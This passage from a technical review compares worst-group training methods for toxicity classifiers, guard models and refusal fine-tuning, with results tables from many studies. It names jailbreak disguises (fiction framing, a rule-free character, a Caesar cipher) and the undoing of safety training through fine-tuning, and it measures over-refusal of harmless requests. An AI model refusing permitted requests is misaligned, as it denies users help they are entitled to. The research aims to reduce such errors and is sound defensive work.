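| Male | 15 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Other religions | 15 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Female | 14 | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Christian | 9 | 92.6 | 69.2 |

The more often an identity appears in toxic comments, the more often the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about it. A classifier that treated the identity itself as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. But Koh and colleagues caution that some groups may be harder to classify, for example because annotators disagree more about them. Training a separate model on each identity would help settle this, but the groups are too small.

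### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether the more complex methods were worth the trouble. They compared group DRO and Just Train Twice with two kinds of balancing. One draws training examples so that each group appears equally often. The other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The worst-group accuracies on CivilComments, in per cent, were:

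| Method | Uses identity labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average training | No | 61.3 |
| Discarding, to balance classes | No | 51.2 |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 67.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9 |
| Discarding, to balance groups | Yes | 71.8 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 72.0 |

The three methods that use identity labels did not differ significantly. Discarding comments to balance the classes did worse than training on average loss, possibly because it can throw away most of a small group by chance.

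Training on groups balanced by discarding examples was about seven times faster than training with group DRO. It also depended much less on the penalties and early stopping that group DRO needs with large networks. Without them, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points with discarding and 10.3 points with group DRO.

As in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO did clearly better on MultiNLI, reaching 78.0% against 69.6% for the best balancing method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the shortcut in MultiNLI affects few examples. By their count, negation words appear in about 7% of the training pairs, while about 40% of the CivilComments training set mentions an identity. Removing a rare shortcut by balancing sacrifices a lot of useful data, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights more gently. If they are right, group DRO is most likely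 to outperform balancing on safety data in which the misleading pattern is uncommon, such as a dialect that appears in a few per cent of prompts.

### Comparisons from 2026

Scores from tests with 16 groups can't be compared with scores from the four-group version described earlier, which pools all the identities. The model in the table of identities above has its lowest accuracy of the 16 groups, 69.2%, on toxic comments about Christians. Pooling the toxic comments about all eight identities gives about 75%, so the same model would appear to improve by 6 points. For training, Idrissi and colleagues used the four-group version with group DRO, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage against methods that could balance finer groups.

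Scores for the same method also vary between tests that use the same groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report a worst-group accuracy for average training of 63.2% in one experiment and 48.0% in another. Average accuracy was 85.4% in the first and 92.3% in the second, so the data or the training set-up probably differed. It is safest to compare methods within the same experiment.

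Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, tested several kinds of distributionally robust optimisation on the 16 groups. They used a linear classifier and a fixed representation of each comment based on short fragments of text. This makes the objectives easy to compare, but the classifier can't learn better features, so all the scores are low:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
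|---|---|---|
| Average training | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| LV-Group | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Training to minimise average loss came close to producing a classifier that calls every comment harmless, which would be right about 89% of the time. CVaR and chi-square DRO, which focus on high-loss examples instead of using group labels, achieved about half the worst-group accuracy of group DRO. Group labels therefore helped here, although the comparison omits balanced sampling, which might have done as well.

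LV-Group is the method that Chen and colleagues propose. It adds protection against unusual comments that the groups don't capture:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\max_g L_g(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{x \in \Xi_0} \ell(\theta; x)$$

The second term is the highest loss on any single comment in $\Xi_0$, a set that leaves out extreme outliers, and $\varepsilon$ controls that term's weight. The method also drops the outliers from the training data. Dropping the outliers but otherwise using ordinary group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 45.3%, so the gain came from the added term.

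Gourabathina and colleagues released their method in February 2026 as LEIA and now call it MARLA. It trains a model on average loss, finds the directions in the model's internal representation where errors concentrate, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. On CivilComments, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% without any group labels and 72.9% when the researchers used group labels to choose its settings. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 72.9% alongside 58.6% for average training and 69.0% for group DRO on the same 16 groups. So group DRO, with identity labels on every training comment, is no longer the strongest method on this benchmark. However, the leading scores are only a few points higher and have been close to 72% since 2022.

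Gourabathina and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer knows about only one of the identities. They gave each method the labels for that identity and measured worst-group accuracy over all of them:

| Identity known to the developer | Average training (%) | Group DRO (%) | MARLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| LGBTQ | 48.0 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Muslim | 48.0 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

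Group DRO improved results on the worst group by 15 to 19 points, even though its groups left out most identities. Balancing toxic and harmless comments probably accounts for much of this improvement. Retraining only the last layer on balanced classes, with no identity labels in training, gave between 61.5% and 63.1% on the worst group.

However, group DRO guarantees nothing for an omitted group. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission means that either average training already solves the group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or that problem has a solution that performs worse on the omitted group than average training does. The proof does not identify this group or show how large the harm would be.

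A language model may be able to find the missing groups. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They had GPT-4o edit each pattern out of sample texts without changing the meaning. If the classifier's predictions shifted, it had been relying on the pattern. Last-layer retraining with groups built from these patterns reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on the 16 groups, the same as with hand-labelled identities. Developers would not have to annotate every comment for identities, though they would still need identity labels to measure the result.

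### Wrong toxicity labels

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so the labels in safety data are never entirely reliable. Jo and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect group DRO by flipping a random share of the training labels in the two image datasets from earlier sections. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% with 10% flipped and 52.2% with 30% flipped. On the celebrity photographs, flipping 30% of the labels lowered it from 89.3% to 54.8%.

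Their own method, POTER, still reached 85.3% and 78.2% with 30% of the labels flipped. It compares each training example with a small set of correctly labelled examples from the minority groups, and gives more weight to those that resemble reference examples with the same label. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird doesn't resemble the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight even if its loss is high.

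Jo and colleagues did not repeat this test on CivilComments, and their main noise results omit average training, so those results don't show how much of the fall is specific to group DRO. Wrong labels in real safety data are also not random, as the biased labels for African American English described earlier show.

### Ranking, calibration and abstention

Worst-group accuracy depends on the score threshold above which the classifier labels a comment toxic. Moderation systems often use the score itself too, for example to remove the highest-scoring comments automatically and send uncertain ones to a person. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) examined how worst-group training affects these scores.

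Surana took 200,000 comments from the original CivilComments data, of which about 8% are toxic, and trained DistilBERT on 160,000 of them with average training, reweighting and group DRO. Surana grouped the comments by label and by the first identity each one mentioned. Of the 20,000 test comments, 18,217 mention no identity and are called the background.

Several of the measures are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Two versions compare comments about an identity $g$ with the background:

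$$\text{BPSN}(g) = P\big(s(\text{toxic background}) > s(\text{harmless } g)\big)$$

$$\text{BNSP}(g) = P\big(s(\text{toxic } g) > s(\text{harmless background})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") is low when harmless comments about an identity get high scores, and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is low when toxic comments about it get low scores. The error gap is the error rate on comments about an identity minus the rate on background comments, at a score cut-off of 0.5.

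Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Surana sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If the model is 85% confident about 100 comments but right about only 60 of them, that bin is off by 0.25. The calibration gap is the calibration error for an identity minus that for the background.

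Under average training, comments that mention white people had the largest error gap of any identity. The table shows the results for these comments and for the test set as a whole:

| Measure | Average training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error gap, white | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
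| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Calibration error, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Calibration gap, white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |

For comments about white people, group DRO ranked harmless comments better, raising BPSN from 0.780 to 0.866, but ranked toxic ones worse, lowering BNSP from 0.948 to 0.855. BPSN rose for all eight identities, and BNSP fell for all four that had enough toxic comments to measure it. The classifier became no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same identity. In effect, group DRO ranked all comments about an identity as less toxic, so fewer harmless ones are wrongly flagged but more toxic ones get through.

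At the fixed cut-off of 0.5, the error gap for white people barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.205. A better ranking can leave the errors at a fixed cut-off unchanged, because the scores can also shift. Group DRO raised the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.253, and these comments moved down the ranking only because the scores of other comments rose more. The error gap shrank for some identities, for example from 0.093 to 0.070 for Muslims.

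Average training looked well calibrated overall, with an error of 0.013, but it was worse calibrated on every identity than on the background. Group DRO closed these gaps by making calibration much worse everywhere, raising the overall error to 0.134. Reweighting gave better overall calibration than group DRO but tripled the gap for white people.

### Why the scores shift

Part of this effect is predictable when training gives toxic comments more weight than their share of the data. If 8% of comments are toxic and training gives the two classes equal total weight, each toxic comment counts 11.5 times as much as a harmless one. The model then learns odds that are 11.5 times too high. For a comment with a true 20% chance of being toxic, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 2.9, which is a predicted probability of 74%.

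Surana tried to correct the calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores (its log-odds) by a constant. The best constant for all three models was 1, which changes nothing. Temperature scaling can make a model more or less confident, but it can't move a probability across 50%, so it couldn't turn 74% back into 20%, whereas dividing the odds by 11.5 would. Dividing the odds might correct some of the miscalibration in Surana's group DRO model, but probably not all of it, because group DRO's weights change during training and differ between groups.

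### What happens to a moderation threshold

A platform that retrains its classifier with a worst-group method therefore has to choose its cut-offs again. Suppose it automatically removes every comment that scores above 0.9. Under average training, 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people scored above that cut-off, compared with 9.3% under group DRO and 10.4% under reweighting. The platform would remove far more of these harmless comments than before, even though their ranking had improved.

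Raising the cut-off to 0.99 would not completely solve this. No harmless comment about white people scored that high under average training, but 3.3% did under group DRO. That is only about six comments, so the exact rate is uncertain. One harmless remark about how often the police shoot white and Black people scored 0.68 under average training and 0.98 under group DRO.

BPSN and BNSP show what a platform could gain or lose by choosing new cut-offs. If the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen toxic background comment, the platform will on average wrongly flag 22% of harmless comments about white people with average training and 13% with group DRO. If the cut-off is the much lower score of a randomly chosen harmless background comment, the platform will on average miss 5% of toxic comments about white people with average training and 15% with group DRO. Group DRO is therefore better suited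 to a platform that wants to remove only clear cases than to one that wants to catch nearly everything.

Separate cut-offs for each identity helped little. For the model from average training, Surana chose the cut-offs that most reduced the error gaps on validation data. On test data, the gap for white people fell only from 0.199 to 0.197, and the gap for Muslims rose from 0.093 to 0.112. Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones, so no cut-off could separate them. Koh and colleagues avoid measuring AUC within each identity because it assumes the platform can set a different cut-off for each group.

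Platforms can also let the classifier abstain, sending the comments it is least certain about to human moderators. With average training, the overall error rate on the comments it still classified fell from 5.35% with no abstention to 0.75% when it abstained on 30% of comments. The error gap for Muslims almost disappeared at 20% abstention. But the gap for white people was still 0.114 at 30%, because the classifier made many of its mistakes on comments in this group with high confidence.

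Abstention stopped working with group DRO. As the classifier passed more comments to moderators, its error rate on the comments it still decided rose, so its most confident decisions were wrong more often than its doubtful ones. A platform using this model would have its moderators review the wrong comments. Abstention can also harm minority groups without group DRO. Koh and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which it made a standard classifier's performance on these groups even worse.

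Surana's results come from one small model, trained for only two passes through the data. For each identity, the test set had between 83 comments (about Jewish people) and 566 (about women). The confidence intervals account for these small samples, but not for differences between training runs. The classifier also transferred very poorly to a dataset of social media posts, where the AUC of the average-training version fell from 0.940 to 0.564, so the findings may not hold outside news comments.

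Group DRO may also not have been working as intended. Surana had to cut the step size for the group weights from 0.01 to 0.001, and background comments then kept 83% of the total weight. They make up 91% of the test comments, so comments that mention an identity gained only a little weight. Better tuning might give different results. The study still shows that a developer should check calibration and abstention before replacing a classifier, because worst-group accuracy would not have revealed problems with either.

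### From comment filters to guard models

No published study appears to have trained a guard model for a language model with group DRO. The nearest test involves a filter for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 standard American English prompts, about half of them harmful, in five other varieties of English. An open-source filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. The score for a description of a photograph of an unmade bed rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when GPT-5.4 rewrote it in African American English.

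Kim and colleagues then retrained the filter, which is also based on DistilBERT, on data dominated by standard English. They defined 12 groups by language variety and label. Group DRO both samples equally from every group and minimises the worst-group loss. To separate the two effects, they added a version that sampled equally but minimised the average loss. Balanced sampling accounted for most of the improvement, as the results on CivilComments would suggest. A language model generated the dialect prompts, and the researchers checked them with other models, so real speakers' prompts might give different results.

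Guard models have gaps large enough to justify a proper test. The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of safe prompts in its two worst language groups, which cover Indic and Southeast Asian languages. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts in English and a smaller share in every other language group. A guard whose errors are this one-sided may only need a more lenient cut-off in those languages, which is easy to try before any retraining.

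A test of group DRO on guard models could be fairly cheap too. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a guard with 395 million parameters, which labels a prompt in a single pass, could match one with a billion parameters that writes out its reasoning first. A researcher could train four versions of such a guard on the same prompts:

| Version | How it draws training prompts | What it minimises |
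|---|---|---|
| Average training | At random | Average loss |
| Class balancing | Equally from harmful and harmless prompts | Average loss |
| Group balancing | Equally from every group | Average loss |
| Group DRO | Equally from every group | Worst-group loss |

Comparing the last two versions would isolate the effect of the worst-group objective, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The researcher should try the same number of settings for each version and choose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. At least five runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

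Ten languages and two labels would give 20 groups. Measuring an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 prompts per group, so the test set would need about 8,000 prompts. Native speakers should write or check the prompts. The researcher should also leave an eleventh language out of the group labels to see whether the method neglects groups that nobody defined.

Worst-group training shifts the scores, so comparing the versions at a cut-off of 0.5 would be misleading. The researcher should first recalibrate each version, then set its cut-off so that all four wrongly flag the same overall share of harmless prompts, such as 1%. The researcher should then compare the false positive and false negative rates in each group, the calibration error, and the error rate that remains after the guard passes the prompts it is least certain about to a person or a larger model.

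The researcher should also repeat the training with some labels flipped, both at random and only in the smallest groups. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, flipping 10% of the training labels at random lowered the small guard's F1 score by only about 0.8 points. But that score was averaged over many benchmarks, and Jo and colleagues' results on photographs suggest that wrong labels could lower group DRO's worst-group accuracy much more. Group DRO would be worth the extra tuning only if it beat group balancing by more than the variation between runs, and still did so with a realistic share of wrong labels.

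## Worst-group training of refusals from example responses

The simplest form of refusal training, supervised fine-tuning, pairs each prompt with a reference answer and trains the language model to make that answer more likely. Group DRO can use this loss just as it uses a classifier's. But a guard model's loss measures the probability it gives to the right decision, while the fine-tuning loss measures the probability of a whole text, so the group with the highest loss may not be the one where the model makes the most refusal errors.

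### What the loss measures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the reference answer to a prompt $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss on a reference answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. It can be high even if the model almost always refuses. Suppose every harmful request in the training data has the same one-sentence refusal as its reference answer. On requests about weapons, the model refuses 99% of the time but in many different wordings, and it writes the reference sentence with a probability of only 0.1%, so its loss is 6.9. On requests about fraud, it refuses half the time but always in the reference wording, so its loss is 0.7. Group DRO would put more weight on weapons,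 even though the model already refuses almost all of those requests.

Response length also distorts the comparison. A 200-token answer with a loss of 0.5 per token has a total loss of 100, while a 10-token refusal with a loss of 2 per token has a total of 20. Many developers therefore divide the loss by the number of tokens, but this can give too little weight to the first few tokens, which often determine whether an answer is a refusal. If the model gives the correct first token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total loss. After division by length, it adds 0.23 to the loss of a 10-token refusal but about 0.01 to that of a 200-token answer.

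Oren and colleagues had the same problem with hard topics such as long news stories, so they subtracted an estimate of each topic's lowest achievable loss. They estimated this loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. An error that is the same for every topic doesn't affect the result, because only the differences between topics matter. In refusal training, harmless requests will usually need a larger correction than harmful ones, since a helpful answer can take many more forms than a refusal.

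A developer can also make the reference answers less unusual for the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model restates refusals from an outside dataset in its own words. If the references in one language came from human translators and those in another came from the model, rewriting both this way would make their losses easier to compare. The method would work poorly in languages the model writes badly.

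Another option is to train on the probability of refusing. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, start from a helpful but unsafe model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and look for a model $\pi_\theta$ that stays close to it while meeting a limit on every prompt:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \text{ for harmful } x, \quad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \text{ for harmless } x$$

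Here $y_r$ is a refusal, and the first term measures how far the model's answers to harmless requests have moved from the original ones. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts with certainty and the remaining 5%, all in Hausa, with probability 0.2. The average refusal probability is 0.96, which satisfies a limit of 0.9 on the average, but the Hausa prompts violate the limit on individual prompts.

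In effect, every prompt is its own group. A prompt's weight rises while it violates its limit. The method can relax a limit for a penalty, so that a mislabelled prompt doesn't dominate training. Hounie and colleagues tested small language models on safety and two other tasks, and report fewer severe violations with little loss of performance. But $y_r$ is still a particular text, so a model could satisfy the limit on harmless prompts by refusing them in different words.

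### Two groups for every category

Merging harmful and harmless requests into one group hides errors when a developer measures accuracy, as the first section showed. In training, it also puts more weight on the wrong requests. Suppose the losses can be compared directly, and the model has a loss of 0.2 on harmful chemistry requests, 1.8 on harmless ones, and 1.1 on both kinds of cybersecurity request. If each category is one group with equal numbers of both kinds, chemistry has a loss of 1.0 and cybersecurity 1.1. Group DRO would then put more weight on cybersecurity, although harmless chemistry requests have by far the highest loss. If each category were split into harmful and harmless groups, it would put the most weight on harmless chemistry requests.

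If a category contains only harmful requests, a model can reach the lowest possible loss on it by refusing them all. Giving that category extra weight then pushes the model towards refusing every request on the subject, including harmless ones.

Harmless examples from elsewhere don't necessarily prevent over-refusal. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests in several disguises, such as a scene for a novel. The model's over-refusal rate on a hard part of OR-Bench, which tests harmless prompts near the boundary, rose from 25.7% to 65.6%. Adding 2,000 ordinary harmless requests to the training data raised it to 72.7%. Putting harmless requests into the same disguises as the harmful ones gave a rate of 76.0%.

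The harmless requests in these experiments came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and included questions such as how to reduce air pollution. They were probably too different from the sensitive subjects in OR-Bench to teach the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Changing the proportion of harmless examples didn't solve the problem. In related tests, Wu and colleagues kept the harmful examples fixed and varied the number of harmless ones from a quarter of that number to twice as many. Over-refusal ranged from 49.1% to 75.0%, with no steady trend.

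Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe a way to produce closely matched groups in many languages. They had a language model replace the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps, for example one for an illicit substance. The model then translated the template and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms, so the harmful and harmless requests in each language have nearly the same wording.

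The labels on the harmless requests are doubtful. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to review a sample, and the reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. If a model correctly refused many of the disputed requests, its loss on them would be high, and group DRO would put more weight on training it to answer them.

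### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

The clearest direct use of group DRO in refusal training is *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2025). They wanted a model's safety training to survive when the company that trained it lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. A small number of harmful examples in a customer's data can undo the safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it.

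Their safety data consist of 2,000 potentially harmful prompts, each with a safe response. To form groups, they first train a model on these data in the ordinary way. They then run a trial fine-tuning on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and check at $T$ points whether the model's answer to each safety prompt has become harmful:

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\right)$$

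$\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 if it is safe, and $\text{HS}_i^0$ is its value before the trial. Examples that the model forgets at least once form the "vulnerable" group, and the rest form the "invulnerable" group. Like Just Train Twice, the method identifies neglected examples from a first model's errors, so it needs no labels for language or topic.

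The groups are useful only if the trial predicts what will happen with a customer's data. Chen and colleagues found that a model forgot roughly twice as many examples when a tenth or a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when none was, but it forgot many of the same examples each time. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially across three fine-tuning tasks. The loss on vulnerable examples was more sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters, which helps explain why the model forgets them first.

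The second stage trains a new model on both groups. For each group $g$, it uses a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after a small change $\epsilon_g$ to the parameters:

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_g(\theta) + \lambda\,L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

The change moves the parameters in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest, to simulate the damage that later fine-tuning might do. If the ordinary loss is 0.4 and the loss after the change is 1.0, $f_g$ is 0.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to give safe responses and then learns to keep giving them when its parameters change.

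Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a group at random using the current probabilities $q_g$, which start out equal, and take a batch of examples from it.
2. Find the change $\epsilon_g$ and calculate $f_g$.
3. Multiply the group's probability by $\exp(\eta_q f_g / q_g)$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model to reduce $f_g$.

This is group DRO with the weights used as sampling probabilities. As in Soma and colleagues' algorithm, dividing by $q_g$ corrects for the uneven sampling. Chen and colleagues say the best solution has equal values of $f_g$ in both groups, but minimising the maximum doesn't guarantee this, because if one group is inherently harder, its loss can remain higher.

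The tests used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four customer tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). A tenth of each customer's data was harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new harmful prompts that a moderation model classified as harmful. Vaccine, which makes the model's internal representations harder to disturb, had the lowest average harmful score of three earlier defences.

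| Customer's task | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.87 | 27.69 | 20.00 |
| AG News | 33.07 | 30.28 | 21.12 |
| GSM8K | 41.63 | 34.66 | 31.08 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.48 | 32.47 | 27.09 |
| Average | 34.51 | 31.28 | 24.82 |

The average harmful score fell by 9.7 points, or 28%, and average performance on the customers' tasks rose slightly, from 56.23 to 56.77. The method also lowered the harmful score on Qwen2.5-7B, to 22.11 from 33.07 with plain safety training, even though Chen and colleagues reused the groups they had found with Llama 2. Even with the method, about a quarter of the Llama model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful.

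### How much of the gain comes from the groups?

On SST-2, Chen and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Training method | Harmful score on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 32.87 |
| No grouping | 26.42 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 |
| Fixed importance sampling of the two groups | 28.64 |
| Full method, with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
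| Full method | 20.00 |

The full method lowered the harmful score by 12.87 points. The version without groups lowered it by 6.45 points, presumably because it kept the parameter changes. Grouping added the other 6.42 points, about half of the gain. No experiment tested group DRO without the parameter changes, so we can't tell from these figures how much it would achieve alone.

Fixed importance sampling did 8.64 points worse than the full method and no better than ignoring the groups. This supports adaptive weights more strongly than the CivilComments results, where balanced sampling matched group DRO. But Chen and colleagues describe the fixed method only as sampling by inverse group frequency. If a fifth of the examples were vulnerable, that description could mean drawing the two groups equally often or drawing the vulnerable group 80% of the time. Equal sampling would be an important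 comparison because Chen and colleagues expect their own sampler to approach equal probabilities by the end of training.

The paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on a difference between two of these scores is about 2 points. Chance could therefore explain the 1.08-point worsening from wrong groups and the 2.22-point gap between fixed sampling and no grouping, but it is unlikely to explain the 6.42-point effect of grouping.

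Harmful scores are reported only as averages over new prompts, which were not assigned to the vulnerable or invulnerable group. The experiments therefore show that a worst-group method improved average safety after fine-tuning, but not that the worst group gained most. They also don't show whether the method narrows gaps between languages, topics or the people a prompt is about.

Over-refusal is also missing, because all the safety data are potentially harmful prompts with safe responses. A model that refused everything would have a harmful score of zero. Performance on the customers' tasks shows that the model still answers ordinary requests, but those tasks contain few requests that merely sound harmful. A version that also covered over-refusal would add harmless prompts of this kind, count how often the model starts to refuse them during the trial fine-tuning, and train on four groups.

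### Consistent decisions across disguises

In their August 2026 work on disguised requests, Wu and colleagues instead treat all versions of one request as a group. They put each of 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise, including academic research, fiction and a demand to play a character without rules. The reference answer to each disguised request restates the plain request and then gives the model's own earlier response to it, so the references are already in the model's words.

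Their method, anchored group-consistent refusal training, scores the model's decision at the first token of its response. The score $s$ is the model's highest raw score for any token that typically opens a refusal, minus its highest for any token that typically opens an answer. A positive score means the model is leaning towards refusal. At each step, training draws three versions of one request and adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

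$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.3\left(\text{Var}(s) + \max(0,\; 5 - z\,\bar{s})\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the three versions, and $z$ is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose the scores for a harmful request are 6, 5 and −2. Their average is 3, so the second penalty is 2. Their variance is 12.7, mostly because the third disguise works. If all three scores were −4, the variance would be zero, but the second penalty would be 9 because the model would be consistently wrong.

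Group DRO compares groups by their average loss, so the average for a request can stay low even when one disguised version of it succeeds. The variance penalty targets this case, but it gives no extra weight to the requests or topics on which the model does worst.

The score is also only a rough guide to refusal. It uses just the first token of each typical opening, and one refusal opening is "I cannot", so a helpful answer that begins with "I" looks like a refusal. The openings are all in English.

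On Qwen2.5-7B, Wu and colleagues measured refusal of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench in five rewritten forms, and over-refusal on OR-Bench:

| Training | Harmful requests refused (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Plain refusal training | 36.0 | 78.9 |
| Shared disguises, no penalties | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Shared disguises, variance penalty only | 51.2 | 74.5 |
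| Shared disguises, direction penalty only | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Shared disguises, both penalties | 46.7 | 17.4 |

With both penalties, the model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the original model did. Neither penalty achieved this alone. Plain refusal training improved safety less and tripled over-refusal. The shared disguises produced the largest gain in safety. The penalties reduced that gain somewhat but made over-refusal much less frequent.

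Much of the improvement in refusing harmful requests comes from one of the five forms, a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. With a Qwen model as the judge, refusal of the cipher requests rose from 10.2% to 97.3%, which accounts for 17.4 of the 24.6 points gained on average. With GPT-4o as the judge, the original model already refused 97.7% of the cipher requests, and the average rose only from 48.2% to 59.4%. The two judges probably differ in whether they count a garbled answer as a refusal. With the Qwen judge, refusal of harmful requests in their plain form fell from 66.4% to 63.4%.

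Over-refusal also fell with GPT-4o as the judge (from 23.2% to 16.6%), but results on other tests and models were mixed. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, over-refusal rose from 10.7% to 16.3% for Qwen but fell from 14.4% to 12.9% for a Llama model and from 13.3% to 11.4% for a Mistral model. On OR-Bench, it rose from 30.9% to 38.9% for the Llama model and from 16.1% to 28.5% for the Mistral model. The result for Qwen also depends on the target score of 5 in the second penalty. A target of 2.5 gave 29.3% over-refusal, and 7.5 gave 49.4%.

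Wu and colleagues cite group DRO but do not compare their method with it. Their data would suit such a test, since seven disguises and two labels make 14 groups, each with 250 harmful or 500 harmless examples. A researcher could train one model with equal sampling from these groups, one with group DRO and one with the consistency penalties, then compare both kinds of error for each disguise.

### More data or more weight?

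If a developer has 20 refusals in Hausa and gives each 50 times its usual weight, they count as much as 1,000 examples but still cover only 20 requests. New data can add variety. For example, Neuwinger and colleagues' October 2026 dataset expands 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

They fine-tuned several models on part of this dataset together with general instructions, then added a round of preference-based training, which the next section explains. The table compares the percentages before and after for three models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The averages exclude English. The worst language is the one with the highest rate at each stage, so it may differ before and after.

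| Model | Harmful compliance, average | Harmful compliance, worst language | Over-refusal, average | Over-refusal, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 31.8 → 9.7 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 24.0 → 27.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 38.6 → 23.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 11.3 → 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 30.9 → 6.4 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 14.5 → 16.4 |

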